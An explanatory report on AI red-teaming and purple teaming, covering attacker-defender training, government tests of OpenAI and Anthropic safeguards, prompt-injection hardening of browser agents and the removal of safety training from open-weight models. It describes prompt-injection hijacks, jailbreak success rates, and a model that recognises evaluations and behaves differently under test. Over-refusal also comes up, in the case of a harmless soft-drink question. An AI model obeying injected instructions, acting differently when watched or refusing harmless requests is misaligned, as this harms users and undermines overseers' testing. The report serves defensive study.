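In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as an attack, then answers the attack without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a separate model judges the outcome. Some of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses if it refuses those.

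Training the defender alongside the attacker made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed model used the same tactic, out of a list of 35, in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the defender kept learning too. Once the defender learns to resist a tactic, the attacker no longer earns a reward for using it, so the effect is similar to that of PIPETTE's dictionary.

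Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither role could gain by changing its behaviour, the defender would answer every possible prompt in a way the judging model accepts as safe. They acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and in their own tests it fell far short of this result. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads over several turns of conversation, succeeded against 88% of its targets on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before this training and 80% after it. The training game had used only single prompts.

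Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and the defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. They also avoid making one side's loss the other's gain, because the attacker could then win by getting the defender to write gibberish. Instead, the attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.

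One experiment directly tested whether the attacker needs to learn. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, attack success against a Qwen model was 8.5% after the two models had trained together, and 16.6% when the attacker had learned only to write in the right format. On HarmBench, another collection, the difference was much smaller, 4.7% against 5.1%.

The loss of usefulness depended heavily on the model. After joint training, the Qwen model answered 94.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 100%. A Llama model trained the same way answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%.

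Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, alternate between updating the attacker and the defender. Their results seem at first to contradict PIPETTE's. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time on a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, and 31.7% of the time on one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more harmless requests. The researchers found that a weak attacker loses too often early in training for the defender to learn much from it.

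The two findings are compatible if an attacker needs both strength and variety. A defender learns little from an attacker that rarely succeeds, or from one that keeps succeeding in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attackers narrow to a few ways of framing a request, and two existing methods for encouraging variety in wording did not fix this. They suggest that the narrowing may be why their defenders did poorly on an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks. Like He and colleagues, they conclude that variety has to be measured by strategy, although they had not yet tested a reward for that kind of variety.

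### Why a trained fix differs from a software patch

Programmers who fix a flaw in ordinary software can usually point to the lines they changed. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space with room for 20 characters without checking the name's length, the danger that Meta's benchmark looked for in uses of strcpy. A patch adds a check that rejects longer names. The patch may be incomplete or introduce a new flaw, but if the check is correct, no long name can overflow that space again, and another programmer can confirm this by reading the code.

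Adversarial training makes small changes to a huge number of weights so that safe responses become more likely on the training examples. The developer hopes the same changes will protect against similar attacks, but can't tell from the weights how far that protection extends. The developer can only find out by testing, and each test covers only a sample of the possible attacks.

A model may remain vulnerable even to the attacks used in its training. On average, each new version of Llama 2 resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds. That can be real progress for a language model, although a software company would consider a patch faulty if a tenth of the flaws it was meant to fix remained.

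A single failed retest doesn't prove that an attack has been fixed, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who can try it 250 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. He and colleagues set their agents to pick the likeliest output at every step, which makes results easier to repeat but leaves out failures caused by randomness. A developer whose product does use randomness needs to run each attack many times and report how often it works.

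Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. Qwen3-4B lost up to 12 of the 60 ordinary tasks it had been able to do, and Ge and colleagues warn that new weaknesses may appear after each update. A detection engineer can check a new rule against last week's logs and remove it if it causes trouble, but a developer who retrains a model has to test the whole model again, including on ordinary tasks and the attacks it resisted before. The developer can keep the old version in case the new one is worse. Because the protection from training exists only in the weights, anyone who can alter them may be able to remove it.

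## What joint work adds to AI red-teaming

The operator of a hosted model can fix what an attacker finds by retraining the model or by changing its filters, its monitoring, or what it is allowed to do. Which fix follows, if any, depends on what people do after the attack, and that work has received less attention in AI red-teaming than the attack itself.

AI red-teaming usually produces a list of failures, an attack success rate, or a paragraph in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, presents the core of a red-teaming system as attacks, ways of judging whether they succeeded, and metrics, and only briefly covers the guardrails that come afterwards. In a typical result, reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your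 behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta couldn't rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower with them. A deployer can tell from these ratings that the safeguards matter, but not which attacks got past them in testing or who dealt with those attacks.

With purple teaming, each failure would get a named owner who must fix it, and the red team would attack again after the fix. The testers would check whether anyone noticed the attack, as well as whether it worked. They would also count the harmless requests that the defence blocks or flags by mistake. The defenders would learn how the attack worked so that they could look for others like it.

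### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave two government bodies deep access to their hosted systems: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control that computer and pose as the user on websites the user had logged in to. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

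CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional software and AI models, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends multifunctional teams of this kind. Testers who knew only conventional software might have dismissed the two flaws, and testers who looked only at the model would probably have missed them. OpenAI could also repair the product for everyone at once because people use the agent through its servers. The fix took one business day, but OpenAI doesn't report that CAISI repeated the attack to confirm the fix.

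AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to a purple exercise. From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Because AISI tested the whole product, it also found configuration errors that let harmful material through unchecked, which retraining the model would not have fixed.

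The two institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses they found, some of which Anthropic patched individually. The company learned from one universal jailbreak that the underlying weakness would have allowed other attacks, so it restructured its safeguards. Anthropic does not say how long the fixes took, how many reports it received or how attack success rates changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the restructuring helped.

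In a network exercise, the red team shows the blue team its screen. In these projects, the defenders also gave the attackers inside access and information. OpenAI gave AISI models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off its system for banning accounts. Anthropic let the testers see its classifiers' scores and supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences.

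The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Such access saves testers time, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also let them find some flaws an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public product was.

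### Noticing attacks and counting false alarms

AISI's tests also produced some evidence about detection. Towards the end, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's full moderation system, but they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI concludes that it would probably notice a real attacker doing the same and eventually ban them. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched bans off, so the tests couldn't show how soon a ban would come or whether an attacker could avoid one by spreading the work over many accounts. A retest with bans on could answer both questions.

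Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, the NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and the two repeated the cycle. They tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

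Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Because of the base-rate problem, a small false-alarm rate would matter far more in use than in the test, and the test was too small to rule one out. If it had included 80 harmless prompts, for example, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could still have flagged none of them.

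The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on part of its real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second check, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who hadn't been told about it. This was a small unannounced test of detection, but an easy one, because the red-teamers weren't trying to evade the classifier. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for real traffic, the figure a purple team would most want.

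### Hardening browser agents

Developers also attack and repair their own products continuously, without a government partner. Browser agents need this more than most products because they are more exposed to prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Like PIPETTE's attacker, it is a language model trained with reinforcement learning. It tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the hijacked agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

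OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of attacks to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. These records show defenders how each failure happened, which a success rate alone would not. But OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, and it thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

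Anthropic did publish such a comparison in late 2025, for Claude's extension to the Chrome browser. It ran the same automated attacker against the original and improved safeguards, using four models. Attack success ranged from 7.6% to 11.1% with the original safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with the improved ones. The original safeguards had reduced attack success for Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, only from 8.0% to 7.6%, and a developer who never measured this could easily have believed that they were working.

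These percentages count individual attacks, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If its successes against Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly, it would have succeeded at least once in about three out of four environments, even with the new safeguards. The true share would be lower if the successes clustered in a few vulnerable environments, as they probably did. Anthropic doesn't report that share or how often the new safeguards interrupted harmless work.

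OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, while Anthropic said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Neither company published a direct comparison. Models have improved a lot since then, so automated systems may now compare better with human testers.

Meta took a broader approach with Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email and calendar and run commands. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, published at the launch on 8 September 2026, that Meta's staff had been using the agent since early that year. Meta hardened it using staff experience, red-teaming, and a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. It then opened the bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, and up to $130,000 for a prompt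 injection that affects one user.

Muse is built on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The agent runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and doesn't see the user's real credentials. Everything it does in the outside world goes through a separate control called Sentinel, which it can't override. This limits the damage from attacks that nobody has found yet, which finding and fixing attacks one by one can't do. The bounty pays people outside Meta to find flaws, but Meta still has to assign someone to fix each flaw and someone to attack again.

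### A new label for old work?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic calls any of this work purple teaming. That supports the most serious objection to the term, that good red-teaming has always included fixing and "purple" is only a new label. Miessler made much the same complaint about network security. Testers of Llama 2 were already attacking repaired versions in 2023, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming and describes a red team as simulating attacks to help defenders find effective strategies. By that definition, a red team's job already includes leaving the defenders better off.

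The objection is right about good practice, but published AI exercises have often fallen short of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six of them, on models including GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers of publicly available models often gave no specifics about their repairs. No standard existed for reporting whether repairs had worked, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with a risk. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with developers, but did not include fixing them in the definition.

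Microsoft's published cases have a similar gap. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's AI red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them. Only one of its five case studies reports a repair, which was for a conventional software flaw in a video-processing tool. The product team updated an outdated component and isolated it from the network. None of the five reports a retest. Microsoft may well have fixed the other problems without saying so, but the cases don't show which repairs work.

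The same paper suggests that purple teaming may increase the resources an attack requires more than a single round of red-teaming does. This claim is modest because repeated break-fix cycles would also have this advantage.

More recent accounts say more about repairs, but they still leave out much of what a purple team would record.

| Joint or continuous work | Time to fix | Result after the repair or latest version | False alarms |
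|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | One business day | Not reported | Not reported |
| AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Not reported | Attacks became harder; no figures | Not reported |
| CAISI, AISI and Anthropic's classifiers | Not reported | No figures | Not reported |
| NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Not reported | 94.8% of harmful test prompts caught | None in the test, some in real use |
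| OpenAI's Atlas agent | Not reported | No figures | Not reported |
| Anthropic's Chrome extension | Not reported | Attack success of 1.4–2.4% | Not reported |

The companies chose which projects to publicise, so their unpublished work may be less thorough. It may also include retests that they never mention.

A developer can get much of the benefit of purple teaming without using the term. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise includes who is in charge of each repair and how they will evaluate it, which covers ownership and, in effect, retesting. The list omits whether the defenders would have noticed the attack and how many harmless requests the repair will block. Those two questions are the clearest contribution of purple teaming, because a team can find and fix flaws for years without asking them.

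AI teams could also borrow more of network testing's discipline. OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens* reports that a study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute found weaknesses in how AI red teams model threats, build tools and assess impact. Sinha and colleagues argue that cybersecurity practice would also make testers and developers more accountable to each other. But none of these sources compares joint work with a good written report on the same flaws, so its benefit is as hard to measure here as it is on networks.

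### The cost to independence

Testers who work closely with builders can start to think like them. In *Organization Matters*, which draws on 17 interviews in China, one participant said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, which makes them less creative and leads them into the developers' "defense trap". Deep access can help testers find complicated flaws, but it can also make them less likely to try something the builders never considered.

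Managers can also put pressure on testers. A participant in the same study recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the blue team win. Another participant's team broke into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product and found a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. Both participants worked for outside testing firms, so hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence. The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so the interviews show how such pressure arises but not how common it is.

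Feffer and colleagues see a related problem with release decisions. An internal team may have conflicting interests that keep it from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while an external team might make that recommendation but usually has no power to enforce it.

Government institutes depend on developers for access, though not for income. The companies under test also largely decided what the public learned about the 2025 tests, because their accounts were the main public source. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, issued a short statement and referred readers to the companies' posts for details, as did AISI. AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger may be right, but it appears in OpenAI's post.

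A developer could reduce the problem by separating the people who help improve a defence from the people who judge it. European banks do something similar when they hold a secret test before the joint work. A developer could instead do the joint work first, then bring in a second team that hasn't seen the design and is free to publish what it finds.

Outsiders already do some of this uninvited. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes how researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported a prompt injection flaw in Tabstack, Mozilla's service for automated web browsing. Mozilla patched the flaw and added new isolation around the agent. Brave published its own account, so the public doesn't have to rely on Mozilla's.

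### Harms without an agreed line

A retest is only useful if everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. In the payroll example, the tester either reached the server or did not, but many harms from AI have no such clear test. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming by the kind of risk they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people define or judge differently, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with risks that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. The sorting is open to dispute, since it puts bomb-making instructions in the first group, and the researchers accept that real risks lie on a spectrum.

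Microsoft's red team faces the same difficulty, because people may disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful at all, whereas the severity of a software flaw is fairly easy to assess. In one case study, the team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their sex. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. It could count the women and men, but a developer can't judge from the count alone when the problem is fixed, because one person might want equal numbers and another might want the proportions found in real offices.

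Such judgements take a lot of work. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges worked through the weekend to evaluate every report by hand. If different judges score a model before and after a repair, a change in the scores may reflect how strict the judges are rather than the repair. Developers can guard against this by defining failure in writing first, and having the same people score answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. In specialised fields, developers also need experts, as Anthropic did for nuclear weapons.

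Even a clear definition can make a model too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures led a model to refuse a question about buying a can of Coke. Counting wrong refusals shows how often this happens, but people still have to decide how many they will accept to prevent one harmful answer.

### Violet and chroma teaming

Purple teaming focuses on the AI system, and some researchers want to include the society around it. In 2023 Aviv Ovadya, who had helped to red-team GPT-4, proposed "violet teaming" in the magazine WIRED. A violet team would identify how a model could damage institutions or public goods, and then use the same model to build defences for them. If a model could flood a public consultation with fake comments, a purple team might train it to refuse, while a violet team might also help officials handle the comments. Later that year Alexander Titus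 and Adam Russell broadened the idea, combining red and blue teaming with attention to ethics and social benefit.

There is some evidence for the gap that violet teaming is meant to fill. In interviews for *Organization Matters*, red-teamers gave vague and inconsistent answers about whom they were trying to protect, and few had used any research on the product's users. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that also calls for more public involvement and attention to differences in power. But violet teaming is much harder to check than a purple exercise. A team can rerun a jailbreak in seconds, whereas it might take years to find out whether a public consultation has become more trustworthy, and many other things could affect the result. There is also no single developer responsible for improving the consultation.

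*Can LLMs be Fooled?*, a survey, uses the term "chroma teaming" for combining red, blue, green and purple teams. It describes what each team contributes but not who should pass a finding to whom, or who should test a repair. It also uses "green teaming" first to mean finding cases where seemingly unsafe content is useful, and later to mean generating innovative solutions. Green teaming in the first sense could still help a purple team by supplying the suspicious-looking but legitimate requests it needs for counting false alarms.

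## Why the method fits released weights poorly

OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every user at once because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because people run their copies on machines the developer cannot access.

Meta, which brought the term "purple teaming" to AI, released model weights again on 15 October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, a language model for coding and agentic tasks. It has 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

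A purple exercise needs a system both teams share, activity the defenders can see, a defender who can change the system, and a retest. After the weights are released, the developer can no longer rely on having any of these.

### What publication does to each condition

The manufacturer's red team attacked the same laptops that its blue team defended. Muse Spark Open has no single system for both teams to work on. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered the model through their servers on the first day, and four sites where people could download it. Each company can add its own filters, instructions and logging, or none. People can also run the whole model at home on two Apple desktop computers. An attack that fails in one of these places may work in another, so Meta's red team can test the weights but not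 all the systems that people build around them.

Meta also can't watch what people do with their copies. Hosting companies see only their own customers' traffic, and someone running the model at home may be the only person who sees that activity. Download counts are a poor substitute for monitoring. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains that a company may download a model once and use it for a very large service, while automated software that repeatedly fetches the same model inflates the totals. The counts still agree well with other usage data, so they can show broad trends, but not attacks. AISI's jailbreak work set off many warnings at OpenAI, but the same work on a private copy of an open model would set off none.

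If Meta learned of a new attack, it could train and publish a better version. The hosting companies might switch quickly, but everyone else would have to choose to download it, and the old version would still work. Ordinary software has a similar problem, since many people put off security updates. The problem is milder there because a software flaw usually endangers the person running the program, who therefore has a reason to install the patch, whereas a model's user may want to keep a flaw in its refusals.

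Developers can't recall the old copies either. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traces what happens to models after people deliberately remove their safety training. It found 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, between January 2024 and March 2026. Users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged them, so most of the copies were in other people's accounts. One account that had published 11% of the repackaged copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. That didn't remove the copies in other accounts, including one that had published three times as many.

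Hugging Face flags some models that lack safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study that counted differently, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the site. Hugging Face had flagged about 17% of them.

A retest has less value too, because it covers only one version. If Meta improved Muse Spark Open and found that an attack no longer worked, the result would not apply to versions other people had already changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that 21% were of fine-tuned models, and at least 7% were of models altered two or more times. Each alteration can weaken an earlier fix, and whoever makes the change may never check. Meta encourages such changes. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), on the day of the model's release, a Meta team announced tools for training it further.

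### A willing deployer and a misusing holder

How much this matters depends on what the person holding the weights wants.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on Muse Spark Open. It wants protection from outsiders, such as a fake hotel whose web page hides an instruction to send customers' card numbers elsewhere, or a user who tries to get the assistant to write malware. The company keeps logs and can change the assistant at any time, so its red and blue teams can run much the same exercise as the manufacturer's.

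Now suppose a fraudster downloads the same weights to write phishing emails. The fraudster controls the system, so the attacker is also the only person who could add a guard model such as Llama Guard. The fraudster doesn't need to get past the guard, because they can leave it out.

| Condition | Travel company | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| A shared system | The company's assistant, or a test copy of it | A private copy that no defender can reach |
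| Visible activity | The company's own logs | Visible only to the fraudster |
| A defender who can change the system | The company's staff | Only the fraudster, who doesn't want to |
| A retest | On the company's own version | The developer can test its own copy, not the fraudster's |

The travel company is still worse off in one way than a company using a closed model, because an attacker could download Muse Spark Open and try thousands of injections on a private copy before sending one to the company. This testing is less useful to the attacker because the private copy lacks the company's own filters, instructions and limits on what the assistant may do.

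The company can also weaken its model by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which further training on harmless material damaged a model's safeguards. If the travel company trains the model on its booking records, it therefore has to retest refusals and resistance to injections, as well as bookings. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page for users of a smaller open model from Meta, similarly says deployers need additional testing with data from their own use.

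Some deployers fit neither description. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to mainstream models and to a model it commissioned to refuse almost nothing. This company could run a purple exercise to defend its servers against attackers, but it does not want to stop its customers from getting answers that other companies' models would refuse.

Not everyone who wants a model without refusals means harm. The researchers found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and judged 25% of them explicitly malicious. The other 75%, which included general chatbots, security tools and document-processing programs, could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A developer who can't see how people use its model can't tell these groups apart.

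### How long safety training lasts

Safety training travels with every copy of a model, but anyone who holds the weights can try to remove it.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well safety training survives alteration in 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They altered each model in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, since a badly damaged model would be of little use to a criminal.

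Every model scored above 0.74 after the alteration that worked best on it, including all five hardened ones.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers who propose defences against tampering commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, each step being one small update to the weights. When other people tested the defences, the best ones lasted several hundred steps.

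These scores measure how detailed and convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer can still be wrong. The tests also deal with refusals, and removing a model's refusals doesn't give it dangerous facts it never learned.

Size may also offer some protection. Muse Spark Open is about a hundred times larger than the largest of the 21 models, and altering a model of that size takes much more computing power. Most people who remove safety training choose easier models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models and their copies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits laptops and home graphics cards. But the cost of computing would deter a hobbyist more than a well-funded group, and only one person has to succeed, because that person can share the altered model.

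The work is also getting easier. In November 2025, free software automated much of the process. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

### Muse Spark in April 2026

Meta's rating of the first Muse Spark depended partly on safeguards that can't be released with a model's weights. The model began powering the company's assistant, Meta AI, in April 2026. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would materially help someone cause such harm. With safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower", the level its rules require for release. It also rated the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of the model as "moderate or lower".

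The safeguards against chemical and biological misuse included refusals, systems that detect and deter people who persistently misuse the model, and longer-term monitoring of possible attackers. Meta can detect and monitor misuse because people reach the model through its servers. Even the refusal rates in the report, such as 98% on one set of biological requests, come from tests of the whole deployed system, so they don't measure how often the weights alone would refuse.

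Some of the repairs also depended on Meta hosting the model. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch. In Meta's tests without those system protections, an automated attacker that adapted over several conversation turns succeeded against the model 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported at the time that the model would run mainly in Meta's own products, unlike the Llama models, and that Meta hoped to open later versions. In October, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the company usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark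 Open*). That policy would have applied to Muse Spark in April, when it was the strongest model Meta had released.

### What travelled with the weights in October

Meta had stronger models by the time it opened Muse Spark. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* on 2 September that Meta still planned to open version 1.2 and hadn't decided what to do with version 1.3, which it had already released. Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, followed soon afterwards and remains closed.

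Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with additional safety training. According to PyTorch, that training was meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta evidently expected people to run it without the protections that surround its hosted models.

| Safeguard on the hosted model | Does it come with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes, with more added, but the holder can try to remove it |
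| Filters and other guardrails around the model | No; the deployer has to supply them |
| Detection of persistent misuse | No |
| Long-term monitoring of possible attackers | No |
| Patches for newly found jailbreaks | Only those that Meta trained into the weights before release |

Meta gives few details of its testing in the announcement. It reports strong safeguards in the categories it measured and says the model met the release thresholds in its rules. It refers readers to the model's documentation for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", but as of early December that report does not appear to be out. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an earlier, hosted version.

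In its announcement, Meta gives no risk rating from before or after the extra training and doesn't say whether anyone tried to remove that training before the release. A test like Hossain and colleagues' would be especially useful here because it would show what someone could get from the model by altering it for misuse, while ordinary jailbreak tests show only what someone could get from an unaltered copy.

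Meta published risk ratings for Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model derived from Muse Spark and released in August. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model's documentation, rates the risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. It marks the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control as "inferred", so Meta presumably based them on a related model's results.

The April ratings are still useful for judging the October release. On a hosted model, the rating after safeguards describes what users can reach, but someone who removes the safety training from an open model gets something closer to the version that Meta rated as high risk. How close is uncertain. The extra training may be harder to remove than the original, but version 1.2 is probably more capable than the model Meta rated in April.

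By October, Meta had added safety training, and Muse Spark was no longer its best model. The second change fits Wang's policy but doesn't make the weights any less dangerous. It makes releasing them more reasonable only if attackers could already get similar help elsewhere.

The release may also affect version 1.3, which Meta still hosts. It shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, so an attacker could develop jailbreaks on a private copy of the open model and try them on the hosted one. How many would work depends on how differently Meta trained the two models.

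European law may let regulators see more of Meta's testing. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not apply to models classified as carrying systemic risk.

### Tests and guards that attackers can read

Meta's benchmarks and guard models are public too, which helps both sides.

Willison could criticise the first Purple Llama release because Meta had published the tools and the guide. Deployers can also see which kinds of harm a guard covers, measure its mistakes on their own data, and train it further. But an attacker can download the same guard and keep rewriting a prompt until it gets through, without setting off an alert or losing an account.

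Releasing a guard openly probably helps a deployer who wants to use it more than it hurts, provided the deployer modifies it. Attackers can practise on an exact copy of any guard installed unchanged. Further training on private examples makes the deployed guard differ from the public copy, although the two will still share some weaknesses.

A model may also recognise a public benchmark as a test. If it then behaves better, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Meta then found effects on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly external ones with publicly available materials, and suggests that those materials may have contributed. None of the three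 evaluations concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

A public benchmark still lets outsiders compare models and check a developer's figures, but it provides weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release, including Meta in its announcement, argue that publishing weights improves safety research. *TamperBench* is a good example, because access to the weights, including those of hardened models that other researchers had shared, let Hossain and colleagues show how easily safeguards fail. PIPETTE was also developed by He and colleagues using open models. Researchers outside a company rarely get comparable access to a hosted model, and even AISI and CAISI needed the companies' consent. Findings from released weights come too late for copies already in circulation, but they can improve the next release.

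Meta also wants people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, and no supplier can suddenly change the model. The hospital also has complete logs and the ability to change any part of the system. Customers of a hosted model often lack both, so open weights can make a purple exercise easier for a deployer willing to run one.

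Another argument is that one more open model adds little to what criminals already have. Meta's April report partly supports this. It compared Muse Spark 1.0 with three unnamed open models on tests of the difficult steps in causing chemical or biological harm. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological test, below the best open model's 56.3, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. On the chemical test, Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3. Publishing that version might therefore have added little to the biological risk and somewhat more to the chemical risk. These results are only for version 1.0, however, and the announcement of Muse Spark Open includes no such comparison.

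The argument looks stronger for cyberattacks. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes open models as already extremely useful for organising offensive operations. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in January. In that evaluation, Kimi was competitive with two closed American models on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The American models were only a month or two older.

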